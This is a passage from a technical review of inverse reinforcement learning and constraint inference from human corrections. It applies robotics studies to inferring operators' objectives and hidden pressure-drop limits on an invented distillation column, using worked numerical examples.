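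Losey and colleagues compared all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning in simulations where the person wanted the cup lower. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, both versions behaved identically. When the person also tended to pull the cup towards their own body, they had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning.

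### Results with people

Two further simulations tested whether the shortcuts in the derivation hurt performance much. One compared the rule with a much slower method that keeps a probability for each candidate objective. When the simulated person followed the assumed choice model, the normalised loss was 0.62 with the rule and 0.55 with the slower method. The other simulation compared a robot using the rule with one that bends its path in response to each push but learns nothing about the objective. The learning robot needed fewer corrections, and after four of them it kept clear of a laptop without further correction.

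Losey and colleagues then ran two studies with a real robot arm. In the first, ten people corrected the arm as it carried a cup, to make it keep the cup upright, carry it lower or avoid a laptop. Each person worked with both the learning robot and a conventional one that learned nothing from being pushed. The learning robot needed significantly less force and contact time, and its movements came closer to the intended ones. On seven-point scales, where higher was better, people rated the learning robot 5.10 and the conventional one 1.70 for understanding what they wanted, and 4.80 and 1.80 for collaboration. They did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable. One person commented that a hard enough push seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

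Twelve people took part in the second study, which compared the two versions of the rule. In one task, only the weight on the cup's height was wrong; in the other, the weight on its angle was wrong too. One-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. When both weights were wrong, it also ended up closer to the right objective. When only the height weight was wrong, it kept the angle weight closer to correct but learned the height weight significantly less well. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants thought one-at-a-time learning interpreted their corrections better, though the experimenters had told them which version they were using.

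The first study supports learning from corrections over ignoring them, but both studies took place under favourable conditions. The experimenters chose each objective and showed participants the path they wanted, so there was no doubt about what a correction meant. The robot had at most three features to consider, and the relevant one was always among them. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds.

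### Corrections that belong together

The derivation also assumes that corrections are independent once the objective is fixed. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where this fails. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong part of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction leaves the bag squeezed or stretched until the person moves the second arm to match. A learner that considers the first push by itself concludes that the shape of the bag doesn't matter.

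Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of corrections under each candidate objective:

D = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ, w) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖².

R is the value of the path after correction t, aₜ is the push, K is the number of corrections so far, and γ is the weight on effort. The factor δ makes earlier paths count less than later ones. The probability of the sequence depends on how close D comes to the best score achievable under that objective with K corrections. Finding that score takes a long search over when and how hard to push, so the robot does it beforehand for each candidate objective.

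Nine people tested the method, each correcting the arms in five trials. The robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded in 82 per cent of trials when it used the sequence of corrections, 53 per cent when it used only the final path, and 31 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when it treated the corrections as independent. In an earlier online test with 15 people, using the final path worked about as well as using the sequence with one simulated robot, but much less well with two.

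Operators make linked moves too. On a column with adjustable reflux (the liquid returned to the top), an operator might cut the steam, which lets light product escape at the bottom, and then cut the reflux twenty minutes later to correct this. Judged alone, the first move suggests that the operator doesn't care about the purity of the bottom product. The simplest remedy is to compare the plant before the first move with the plant after the last, which corresponds to using the final path. This should work if the operator managed to fix everything, but not if they reached a limit or conditions changed halfway. The engineer also has to decide which moves belong together, because a continuous plant has no equivalent of the end of a robot's task.

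### What changes on a plant

A full movement in the first user study took 15 seconds, but a column may need hours to show the effect of a nudge. Ten minutes after a steam cut, the instruments show the full drop in steam flow but perhaps little of the change in purity. A learner that used those readings would give purity too little weight. The features should therefore come from the steady-state solutions with and without the nudge, which are already in the record of corrections. These solutions replace the robot's calculation of an intended path.

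Predicting only the final values can miss some of an operator's preferences. An operator who wants the column to run more smoothly may end up at almost the same flows and temperatures, so the difference in features is close to zero. Losey and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for preferences about the timing of a movement.

A nudge also changes several variables at once. Every cut of 1 t/h in steam lowers the pressure drop by 8 mbar. If an engineer includes both as features and the operator again wants 17 t/h, all-at-once learning changes the weight on pressure drop eight times as much as the weight on steam. The weights settle at about 0.25 per mbar and 0.03 per t/h. The pressure drop then accounts for more than 98 per cent of the penalty on each extra t/h of steam. If the engineer had recorded it in bar, it would account for almost none. The largest safe α, which was 4 with steam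 alone, falls to about 0.06 when the pressure drop is in mbar.

The one-at-a-time variant doesn't solve this. It would pick the pressure drop every time if pressure were measured in mbar, and the steam every time if it were measured in bar. Sensible scaling would make the choice less arbitrary, but it can't supply the missing evidence. A person can push a robot arm in many directions, but this column's operator can adjust only the steam, and every nudge changes the two features in the same proportion. If the objective is a weighted sum of the features, no number of steam nudges can separate the two weights.

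An operator's comments might help show which objective a correction is meant to change. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with spoken comments such as "Stay far from the cones!" The car and robot in the paper plan with model predictive control, and corrections without comments lead to the same kind of update as in Losey and colleagues. When there is a comment, a language model first identifies the features it refers to. The weights of those features get a large prior variance and the others a very small one, so the correction mainly changes the weights relevant to the comment. The language model also estimates how far to move each weight and gives a confidence value. In simulations, this method reduced the error in the learned objective by more than 70 per cent compared with physical corrections alone.

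The reasons given in a correction log could serve the same purpose. The comment on correction 1, "High dP", points to the pressure drop, so the weight on steam would hardly change. "Column unsteady" is vaguer and should count for less. A comment can also reveal a feature that the engineer hasn't thought of. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses language to specify the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

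Comments matter most when an operator changes a setpoint to influence something they cannot set directly. Correction 5 in the sample record, an unexplained nudge at a feed of 90 t/h, may have been an attempt to lower the pressure drop. If an engineer turns it into a weight on steam, the controller will also hold back steam at low feed. That weight could do more lasting harm than the nudge, which the operator can remove when the feed falls. The list of features should therefore include the quantities that operators watch but cannot set.

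Even then, a weight may be the wrong way to represent the operator's objective. If the weight per mbar is constant, a controller that runs at 17 t/h at one feed rate will run at 17 t/h at every feed rate. At a feed of 100 t/h, this gives a pressure drop of 256 mbar and the column floods.

A more cautious approach learns from corrections only what kind of change to try. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses human corrections to determine the directions in which a robot may adjust its movements and the typical size of the adjustments. The robot then finds the specific adjustments by trying them and checking how well it does the task. On a plant, this would need a measure of success other than the controller's own objective.

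### Learning from whole control records

Studies of IRL in process control have so far used data other than operators' setpoint nudges. In *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy* (2021), Mowbray, Smith and colleagues inferred objectives from 500 simulated runs of a chemical reactor under a conventional controller, with no operator involved. They suggest that such methods could also recover operators' manual adjustments from historical data.

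The controller had to bring a concentration and a temperature to new setpoints. For each, Mowbray and colleagues defined three features: how close it was to its setpoint, how much error had built up, and how fast the error was changing. They then looked for weights under which an RL controller would produce the same average features as the records. In each round, they changed the weights in proportion to the difference between the recorded features and the RL controller's. The rule for corrections has the same form, but it compares two options that an operator had at one moment rather than whole runs.

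The search took three or four rounds in the two cases where it started from scratch, and the RL controllers imitated the originals fairly well. The weights are harder to interpret. The table shows the weights on closeness to each setpoint.

| Controller and task | Weight for concentration | Weight for temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Well tuned, first pair of new setpoints | 0.137 | 0.652 |
| Well tuned, another pair of new setpoints | 0.664 | 0.052 |
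| Sluggish | −0.259 | −0.182 |

The first two rows describe the same controller, yet temperature seems to matter far more in one and concentration in the other. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of weights can reproduce the same behaviour. This hardly matters for copying a controller, but an engineer who wants to know what operators care about should check whether the estimated weights stay the same when conditions change.

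The controller in the last row was so slow that many runs ended before it reached its setpoints. The method assumes that recorded behaviour is nearly the best possible for some objective, so it produced negative weights, which imply that the controller was avoiding the setpoints. Mowbray and colleagues overcame this by training the RL controller further on the true objective, which they knew. Records of slow manual control could mislead an engineer in the same way, but the engineer would not have the true objective to correct the mistake.

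*Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses records that mix several modes of operation. Its method infers the mode of each run from the data and learns an objective and a control policy that depend on the mode. Lin and colleagues tested it on a simulated bioreactor whose product forms at different rates in its two modes, and on a simulated reactor with a target temperature of either 86 or 90 °C. Each test used 2,112 runs. An RL controller generated the bioreactor runs. For the other reactor, they tried both an RL controller and a conventional one.

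The learned controllers imitated the originals in both modes, though a small temperature error remained in one test. Lin and colleagues present these results mainly as plots, so it is hard to say how accurate the learned objectives were. They also report that, because the continuous reactor responded slowly, the method needed more data and was less stable in training. Their runs from the conventional controller contain more than 600,000 samples, while a plant may record only a handful of corrections in a month.

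Separating modes could still be useful for corrections, because shifts may have different preferences and a plant may need different weights for different products. Weights averaged over all of them might not match the objective of any one shift or product. If the log records the shift and the product, an engineer can estimate separate weights without inferring the mode, although each estimate then uses fewer corrections.

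## Recovering hidden limits from clamps and tightened limits

An operator worried about the pressure drop on the invented column can change only the steam, so the log contains several different steam limits even though the operator has a single pressure-drop limit in mind. Copying one of the steam limits into the controller would be a mistake, because each suits only the feed at which the operator set it. Operators on real units likewise clamp a flow or a valve to protect a level, a purity or a pump that they cannot adjust directly.

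When the objective is known, constraint inference compares what people did with the better-scoring options they passed up. A limit that rules out those options but allows what people did could explain their choice. The methods below come from machine learning and robotics. Their developers tested them on simulated agents, robot arms and people walking around an obstacle, but not on process plants.

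### The limit that best explains what people avoided

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the task that has the right objective but lacks the hidden limits. They apply the Boltzmann model to whole paths through the task. With a set of limits C, the probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows the path, and 0 if it does not.

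R(ξ) is the path's score, already multiplied by β, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that C allows. Each added limit removes paths from that sum, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best limit is therefore the one that removes the largest share of the behaviour expected without it, without forbidding anything people actually did.

Suppose the feed to the column is 100 t/h and an operator holds the steam at 16 t/h. To keep the sums short, assume the operator can choose only whole values from 12 to 24 t/h, and that β = 1.

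| Candidate limit on pressure drop | Highest steam allowed (t/h) | Expected behaviour removed | Probability of choosing 16 t/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0% | 0.01 |
| 260 mbar | 17 | 78% | 0.05 |
| 250 mbar | 16 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 240 mbar | 15 | over 99.9% | 0 |

The 240 mbar limit rules out the most behaviour, but the operator's own choice breaks it. Of the remaining limits, 250 mbar is by far the best explanation. Any limit from 248 to just under 256 mbar would fit equally well here, because it allows the same whole-tonne flows. With finer flow steps, the method would return the highest pressure drop that operators had accepted, because that is the tightest limit nobody had broken.

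Only readings taken after the column has settled at the operator's value should count as demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry require that no demonstration violate the limit, and warn that the method may otherwise learn a looser one. In the sample record, the pressure drop was 264 mbar before correction 3. If the engineer treats that reading as accepted by the operator, the method cannot infer a limit below 264 mbar.

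The method also needs a restricted set of candidate limits. If any combination of limits were possible, the best explanation would always be that every behaviour not observed is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry suggest using a library of plausible limits or penalising the number of limits. In their tests, they add one simple limit at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

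In a test on a simulated grid with known limits, loosening the stopping rule produced more false limits, while adding demonstrations reduced them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very loose rule, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred limits were false. A plant may record fewer than ten useful corrections in a month, so an engineer should start with a short list of variables and accept a limit only if it improves the fit a lot. The method also missed a real ban on one diagonal move, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move anyway. Slack limits on a plant go undetected for the same reason.

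In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first learned the walkers' ordinary objective from walks without the obstacle, then inferred which squares were forbidden from walks with it. The method found the obstacle but missed parts of its area, and it wrongly marked three clear squares as forbidden. When a controller's objective is in doubt, an engineer could similarly learn normal behaviour from months of low feed and then examine the corrections at high feed.

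### From lists of states to continuous measurements

Scobee and Sastry check states and actions one by one, which is impractical for temperatures and flows that can take any value. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) instead use a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They train a controller to do the task within the network's current limits, then adjust the network to lower the values where the controller goes and raise them where the expert goes. They repeat these two steps, with an extra term that keeps most values close to 1 so that as little as possible is forbidden.

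Anwar and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots, one of which had 113 state variables. The experts never moved backward past a certain point, although moving backward was easier. The learned controllers performed as well as the experts, as did those from an adapted imitation-learning method. But when Anwar and colleagues transferred the limits to other robots, including one with two disabled legs, only the limits from their own method allowed expert-level performance. The limits from the two alternatives also prevented violations, but they seem to have been so restrictive that the robots could hardly do their tasks.

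Transfer matters on a plant too, because a flooding limit should remain valid when steam prices or product targets change. But the method repeatedly trains new controllers in a simulator. Anwar and colleagues say that even building a simulator is difficult for plant controllers, and suggest learning from logs alone as future work.

Researchers have since made some progress on this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 methods or groups of methods, six of them for data that cover only part of the possible behaviour. One, by Quan and colleagues, works from a fixed dataset without further access to the process. It estimates which patterns of behaviour would have scored better than the expert's. Each of these must break a limit, so in each pattern the method assigns a cost to at least one action that the expert never took.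 The survey highlights driving, robot control and sports analytics as applications.

The central problem in the survey is that several limits can explain the same behaviour. Most methods deal with this by assuming the objective is known and choosing the smallest set of limits that fits. Some infer the objective and limits together, but Liu and colleagues say this makes the ambiguity considerably worse.

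Inferred limits are also hard to check. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows the exact limits human drivers observe, so real driving records can't show whether an inferred limit is right. Their benchmark instead adds known limits to simulated tasks and trains artificial experts to respect them. A method's score on such a test is weak evidence of how well it handles tired operators or shift habits.

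For a safety limit, an engineer may prefer a cautious value to the most likely one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. The method aims to return a limit that is, with that probability, at least as tight as the true one. With more demonstrations, the limit can be looser at the same confidence. If the resulting controller performs too poorly, the method indicates that more demonstrations are needed.

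### Learning from direction alone

The methods described so far learn from complete demonstrations. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead learn a hidden limit from corrections to a running model predictive controller, which is closer to the problem on a plant than the other methods are. They use only the direction of each correction, so a person correcting a self-driving car can indicate "left" without judging how far. Ignoring the size of corrections also avoids the overshooting that large ones can cause when a learner treats their size as exact.

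The controller has a known objective J and a limit built from weighted features:

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

The features φ are quantities the controller can calculate from its planned path ξ, and the weights θ are unknown. The first feature has a fixed weight of 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same number would leave the limit unchanged. On the column, a limit on steam that depends on the feed could take the form

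u + θ₁F − θ₂ ≤ 0.

The flooding limit corresponds to θ₁ = 0.15 and θ₂ = 31.25, which is the 250 mbar formula divided by 8.

To keep the plan inside the limit, the controller minimises

J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ)).

The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, so the controller always stays slightly inside it. A smaller γ lets the controller get closer to the limit.

Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a person's correction points in a direction that would reduce this combined cost if the controller used the person's own limit. They also assume that the person acts while the plan is still inside that limit, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. Under each assumption, every correction excludes some of the possible weights. Because the limit is a weighted sum, the boundary of each excluded region is a straight line when there are two unknown weights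 and a flat surface when there are more.

The column shows why the cut falls where it does. Suppose the controller knows how steam and feed affect the pressure drop p, and only the limit L is unknown. It is currently using a candidate limit Lᵢ, and it settles where the benefit of more steam equals the penalty for approaching the limit:

2(18 − u) = 8γ / (Lᵢ − p).

An operator with limit L wants less steam when 8γ / (L − p) is larger than the left-hand side, which happens when L is below Lᵢ. A correction towards less steam therefore eliminates every limit above the controller's current candidate, and a correction towards more steam eliminates every limit below it.

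With one unknown, the best value to try is the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the operators' limit is 250 mbar, but the engineer knows only that it lies between 232 and 272 mbar. Assuming the operator reacts before the pressure drop passes 250 mbar, five ideal corrections at a feed of 100 t/h would proceed as follows.

| Correction | Limit the controller is using (mbar) | Operator wants | Remaining range (mbar) |
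|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | Less steam | 232–252 |
| 2 | 242 | More steam | 242–252 |
| 3 | 247 | More steam | 247–252 |
| 4 | 249.5 | More steam | 249.5–252 |
| 5 | 250.75 | Less steam | 249.5–250.75 |

Each cut halves the range, so five cuts shrink 40 mbar to 40 / 2⁵ = 1.25 mbar. Real operators would probably stop sooner. If we ignore the small distance the controller keeps from its limit, the fourth correction would gain only about 0.2 units of margin an hour, less than the 0.5 units assumed earlier for the effort of making it. The estimate would then stay at 247 to 252 mbar.

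With several unknown weights, Xie and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the set of remaining candidates and use its centre. They prove that the next correction then removes at least 1/r of the set's volume, where r is the number of weights. The guaranteed reduction is half with two weights but only a tenth with ten, so halving the volume could then take seven corrections. Adding features to the limit in case they matter can therefore increase the number of corrections needed.

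The guaranteed reduction also gives a maximum number of corrections:

K = ln(τᵣρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

V₀ is the volume of the initial set of candidates, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person, and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. In a simulated pendulum test with two weights, V₀ was 64 and ρ was 0.02. The formula gives 15.6, which rounds up to 16 corrections. The paper's figure is 17.28 because its calculation omits the factor π. In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. An alternative that also used the size of each correction needed 240, but Xie and colleagues had to adapt it from work on a different problem.

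The method can also report failure. If the person's limit lies outside the initial set, the set of remaining candidates shrinks towards the edge of the initial set. Once the permitted corrections run out, the method checks whether its estimate is close to an edge and, if so, reports that probably no candidate fits. When Xie and colleagues deliberately left the true pendulum limit out of the initial set, the method stopped after seven corrections.

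### Fifteen people with a drone and a robot arm

Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 people at Arizona State University, all new to the tasks. In two simulation games, they used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a narrow gate and a robot arm reaching through a slot. The participants could see the obstacles, but the controller had no information about them. Each person played each game ten times, and a trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. The same people later corrected a real robot arm by hand while it carried a watering pot over a sink, where it had to pour in more than 50 grams of water. Each person had five trials of at most 15 corrections with the real arm.

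| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, simulated | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Robot arm, simulated | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Robot arm pouring water, real | 84.0% | 6.9 |

So a few corrections were usually enough for people with no training in the method. The studies didn't compare it with an alternative, and success meant completing the task, which is possible after learning only part of the limit. For example, the drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so people corrected the drone mostly near the gate's top edge, and the average learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if it has to reach a target below the gate. Similarly, corrections on the column at feeds of 90 to 100 t/h provide no evidence about an unrelated limit that matters only at 60 t/h.

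Most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction. Such a correction can cut the person's true limit from the set, and later corrections can't restore it. In one failed drone trial, the participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and never managed to correct the drone's course. Xie and colleagues average corrections to reduce this risk, and suggest that future work could also make each cut less strict or screen out likely mistakes first.

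### What direction can reveal in an old log

The halving works because the controller tries a new limit after every correction. In an old log, the controller was heading for 18 t/h every time, and the operator always wanted less. The direction of corrections 1, 2 and 3 in the sample record shows that the operators' limit is below 252, 258 and 264 mbar respectively, but the last two bounds already follow from the first. Most of the information in such a log is in the size of the corrections.

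Assuming that people act in time can also lead to a wrong limit here. The pressure drop was already above 250 mbar before each of these three corrections. If the engineer assumes that the operator acted while the column was still within the limit, correction 1 implies a limit above 252 mbar, which excludes the true value. An engineer should apply the assumption only to corrections that came before the trouble, and the timing of the pressure readings may show which ones did.

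### From a clamp on steam to a limit on pressure drop

The alternative is to work out what each correction did to every other variable on the unit. The steady-state formula used earlier to reconstruct the controller's moves does this. At a feed of 100 t/h, the pressure drop was 264 mbar at 18 t/h of steam, and the operator clamped the steam at 16:

264 + 8 × (16 − 18) = 248 mbar.

At a feed of 90 t/h, operators twice brought the steam down to 17.5:

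252 + 8 × (17.5 − 18) = 248 mbar.

The steam flows differ by 1.5 t/h, but the pressure drop is the same. If a variable ends up at almost the same value after every binding correction despite different conditions, it is a good candidate for the one the operators were protecting. The engineer should repeat the calculation for each measurement on the unit and rank the measurements by how little their final values vary relative to their variation in normal operation.

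The controller has no model of the pressure drop, so the figure of 8 mbar per t/h has to come from another source. If the historian stores the pressure drop, the engineer can read its value after the column has settled. The engineer can also calculate the gain from each correction by dividing the change in pressure drop by the change in steam, as long as the feed stayed constant in between.

Operators round down to half-tonne steps, so their limit may be up to 4 mbar above the calculated 248 mbar. Both calculations therefore give a range of 248 to 252 mbar.

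Correction 2, at a feed of 95 t/h, played no part in this estimate and can test it. The highest acceptable steam flow there is

(L − 1.2 × 95) / 8.

The middle of the range, L = 250, gives exactly 17.0 t/h. An operator would enter 16.5 if the limit were between 248 and 250, and 17 if it were between 250 and 252. The operator entered 17, which fits the prediction and narrows the range to 250–252 mbar. A different shift made this correction, which suggests the limit is not one crew's private rule.

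The test is fairly weak, because 95 lies halfway between the other two feeds and many explanations would predict a value close to 17. Predictions outside the original range would test the explanation more strictly. At a feed of 105 t/h, a limit of 250 to 252 mbar implies that operators will reduce the steam to 15.5. Below 88 t/h, the pressure drop should give them no reason to correct the steam.

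The engineer can now also choose a cautious value, in the spirit of Subramanian and colleagues. If every limit between 248 and 252 mbar is equally likely, the true limit has a 90 per cent chance of being at least 248.4 mbar. After correction 2 narrows the range to 250 to 252 mbar, the value at the same confidence rises to 250.2 mbar.

As with objective weights, steam data cannot separate two variables that respond to steam and feed in the same proportion. Suppose the load on the column's condenser, which cools the vapour at the top, also responds to steam and feed in the ratio 8 to 1.2. It would then be as constant as the pressure drop after every correction. Data from a cold day might separate them, because the condenser could take a higher load while the flooding limit stayed the same.

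### Safety margins

An operator who believes the column floods at 260 mbar may keep the pressure drop below 250 mbar to be safe. The corrections would look the same as those of an operator who works right up to a limit of 250 mbar. Constraint inference finds the value operators respect, which is below the physical limit when they keep a safety margin.

The available evidence that plant operators do this is anecdotal. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, quotes Richard McCormick of Mick Automation, which installs such controllers. McCormick describes a "safety cushion" that keeps the process away from its real constraints. He says it varies with operators' knowledge and experience, and he also links it to the variability of the process. If he is right, a limit inferred from manual corrections may include an allowance that a steadier controller doesn't need.

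Comparing operators shows only how their margins differ. If shift A settles at 248 mbar and a more cautious shift settles at 240 mbar at the same feed, their margins differ by about 8 mbar, but the comparison doesn't show any margin that all operators keep. The largest pressure drop that an experienced operator regularly accepts is a better guide to the physical limit than the average across shifts, though it is still a low estimate.

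Readings from just before the corrections can help more. If the separation was already getting worse at 252 mbar, before correction 1, the physical limit is below 252 and the operators are leaving almost no margin. If the column ran normally for hours at 264 mbar, before correction 3, the margin is at least 12 mbar at those conditions. A few minutes of normal running would not be enough to show this, because flooding takes time to develop.

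### When the objective or the operator is wrong

All these methods treat lost margin as evidence of a limit, so a wrong objective can lead them to infer a limit that doesn't exist. Suppose steam has become more expensive and the true optimum is 17 t/h, but nobody has updated the controller. At a feed of 80 t/h, an operator sets a high limit of 17 t/h, as in correction 6. The operator is improving the margin, but the correction costs 1 unit an hour according to the outdated objective. If we interpret the correction as protection against a high pressure drop, it implies a limit of 232 to 236 mbar.

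The mistake is visible here because, in the other corrections, operators accepted at least 248 mbar at higher feeds. If every correction had come at a feed of 80, the log would have contained no evidence of the mistake. Before looking for hidden limits, the engineer should set the prices in the objective to their values on the day of each correction. Any pattern that remains may still reflect a preference or a habit rather than a limit.

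Imperfect operators cause a different problem, because one careless entry can loosen the tightest limit that nobody has broken. If a distracted operator leaves the steam at 17.5 t/h with a feed of 95, the resulting pressure drop raises the inferred limit to 254 mbar, no matter how many colleagues chose 17 t/h.

A choice model that allows for occasional lapses is less fragile. Suppose operators ignore the limit in 5 per cent of corrections, work in half-tonne steps and have a β of 2. The single entry of 17.5 then favours a limit of 254 over 250 by 64 to 1. Each entry of 17 at the same feed favours 250 by about 5 to 1, so three of them outweigh the entry of 17.5. This calculation assumes that the entries are independent. The 5 per cent is a guess, so the engineer should vary it to see whether the answer changes.

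### When nobody measures the right variable

Constraint inference can use only the variables in its data. If operators read the pressure drop from a gauge beside the column and the historian doesn't store it, the engineer could still notice that u + 0.15F is 31 after the corrections at both 90 and 100 t/h. Allowing for rounding down, a limit of about 31.25 on this sum would match the flooding limit exactly.

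Substitutes of this kind can work well as long as their link to the real concern stays the same. In the pouring experiment, Xie and colleagues could not easily describe the state of the water, so they limited the position and angle of the arm instead. On a column, the link may change. If deposits build up and add 10 mbar to the pressure drop, a controller running at the limit of 31.25 will produce 260 mbar and flood the column. An engineer who keeps the estimate up to date would see operators start to enter lower steam flows at the same feed. A gradual drift like this suggests that some unrecorded condition has changed.

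An unmeasured condition that comes and goes is more dangerous. Some feeds make the liquid foam, which causes flooding at a lower pressure drop. Suppose the operators' limit is 250 mbar on clean feed and 238 mbar on foaming feed, and nobody records which feed is running. If the five corrections in the halving example alternate between the two feeds, starting with foaming feed, they leave a range of 244.5 to 245.75 mbar for the limit. That is about 7 mbar too high for foaming feed and 5 mbar too low for clean feed.

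The failure test of Xie and colleagues would not catch this, because it flags only estimates at the edge of the initial set. Contradictory corrections pull the estimate towards the middle, and 245 is well inside the range of 232 to 272. To detect the problem, the engineer has to keep the old corrections and check them against the final limit. Those made on foaming feed would all be for less steam at pressure drops that the limit allows. Finding out what those days had in common would probably require analysing the feed in a laboratory or asking the operators who were on shift.

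## Telling an objective, a hidden limit and a habit apart

Whether a method attributes a clamp to a weight in the objective or to a hidden limit depends on which of the two it was designed to infer. Neither kind of method allows for an operator who types 16 out of habit. An engineer needs to know which explanation is right, because a real limit belongs in the controller's limits, a real preference in its objective, and a habit in neither.

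### One clamp, three explanations

In correction 3, shift C clamped the steam at 16 t/h when the feed was 100 t/h. A hidden limit of 250 mbar explains this, because the column can take 16.25 t/h and operators round down to the half-tonne. An extra weight of 4 on steam explains it equally well, since the operator would then want 18 − 4/2 = 16. A habit of typing 16 also explains it. Fifty more clamps at the same feed and steam price would not distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same clamp.

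Under other conditions, the predictions differ. The table gives the steam flow that the operator would choose under each explanation.

| Feed (t/h) | Controller's optimum (t/h) | Limit of 250 mbar | Extra weight of 4 on steam | Habit of typing 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 90 | 18 | 17.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 90 | 19 | 17.5 | 17 | 16 |
| 80 | 18 | 18 (no correction) | 16 | 16 |

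When the feed falls to 90, only the operator who is protecting the pressure drop uses more steam. When steam becomes cheaper and the controller's optimum rises to 19, only the operator whose objective includes the extra weight uses more steam. The operator acting from habit doesn't use more in either case, so an engineer who has seen both changes can tell the three explanations apart.

It is better if the changes happen at different times. When the feed is 90 and the optimum is 19, the limit and the weight predict flows only half a tonne apart, and rounding could hide that difference.

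### How much one correction proves

Operators don't hit these predictions exactly. Suppose their entries scatter around the predicted value with a normal distribution and a standard deviation σ. If one explanation predicts an entry exactly and another misses it by d, the entry favours the accurate one by

exp(d² / 2σ²) to 1.

A clamp at 17.5 t/h with a feed of 90 is 1.5 t/h from the value that both the weight and the habit predict. If the scatter is 0.5 t/h, the clamp favours the limit by exp(4.5), or about 90 to 1. If the scatter is 1 t/h, the clamp favours the limit by only about 3 to 1, and the engineer would need four independent clamps like it to reach 90 to 1. The engineer should estimate the scatter from repeated corrections under the same conditions before claiming a result.

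Cheaper steam gives a weaker test because the predictions differ by only 1 t/h. An entry of 17 t/h then favours the weight by 7.4 to 1 if the scatter is 0.5 t/h, and by 1.6 to 1 if it is 1 t/h.

The normal distribution also gives large misses almost no probability, which is unrealistic because people sometimes mistype. If 5 per cent of entries could fall anywhere between 12 and 24 t/h, the 90 to 1 ratio drops to about 60 to 1.

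The limit exactly predicts the four binding corrections in the sample record, which were made at feeds of 90 to 100 t/h. The best-fitting weight, 2, predicts 17 t/h every time and misses three of them, by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 t/h. With a scatter of 0.5 t/h, the four corrections favour the limit by about 20 to 1. Including correction 6, the high limit of 17 t/h at a feed of 80 t/h, reduces the ratio to 2.7 to 1, because the pressure drop gave that operator no reason to act.

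The record gives no way to tell the weight from a habit of typing 17, because the steam price never changed. Economists have a similar problem when they try to predict the effect of an untried policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show how buyers would respond to a cut. Researchers therefore estimated what buyers wanted and simulated their response. A model of operators' aims can similarly predict what they will do when steam becomes cheaper, but only if the engineer has picked the right aims.

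### When a limit is the same as a weight

The tie at a feed of 100 t/h arises because a binding limit always pushes the solution exactly as hard as a weight equal to its shadow price. In correction 3, the clamp's shadow price and the weight that explains it are both 4 units an hour for each t/h. A weight stays constant when conditions change, while a shadow price changes to whatever value keeps the solution at the limit. For corrections 1, 2 and 3, the shadow prices are 1, 2 and 4 at feeds of 90, 95 and 100 t/h. An operator with one steady preference about steam would have produced the same value each time.

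This equivalence has led some researchers to ask whether constraint inference needs its own methods. A typical method adjusts the candidate limit, its multiplier λ and the controller's behaviour. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) showed that the multiplier is unnecessary if the set of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each cost in it. The method can then learn λ times the cost as a single quantity, and the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the objective already known.

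Hugessen and colleagues tested their simplified method on five simulated robots that had to respect a limit, usually on how far they could move in one direction. With some adjustments to stabilise training, the method earned more reward before the first violation than a standard constraint-inference method, and it generally broke the limit less often. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the controllers, so the researchers don't conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

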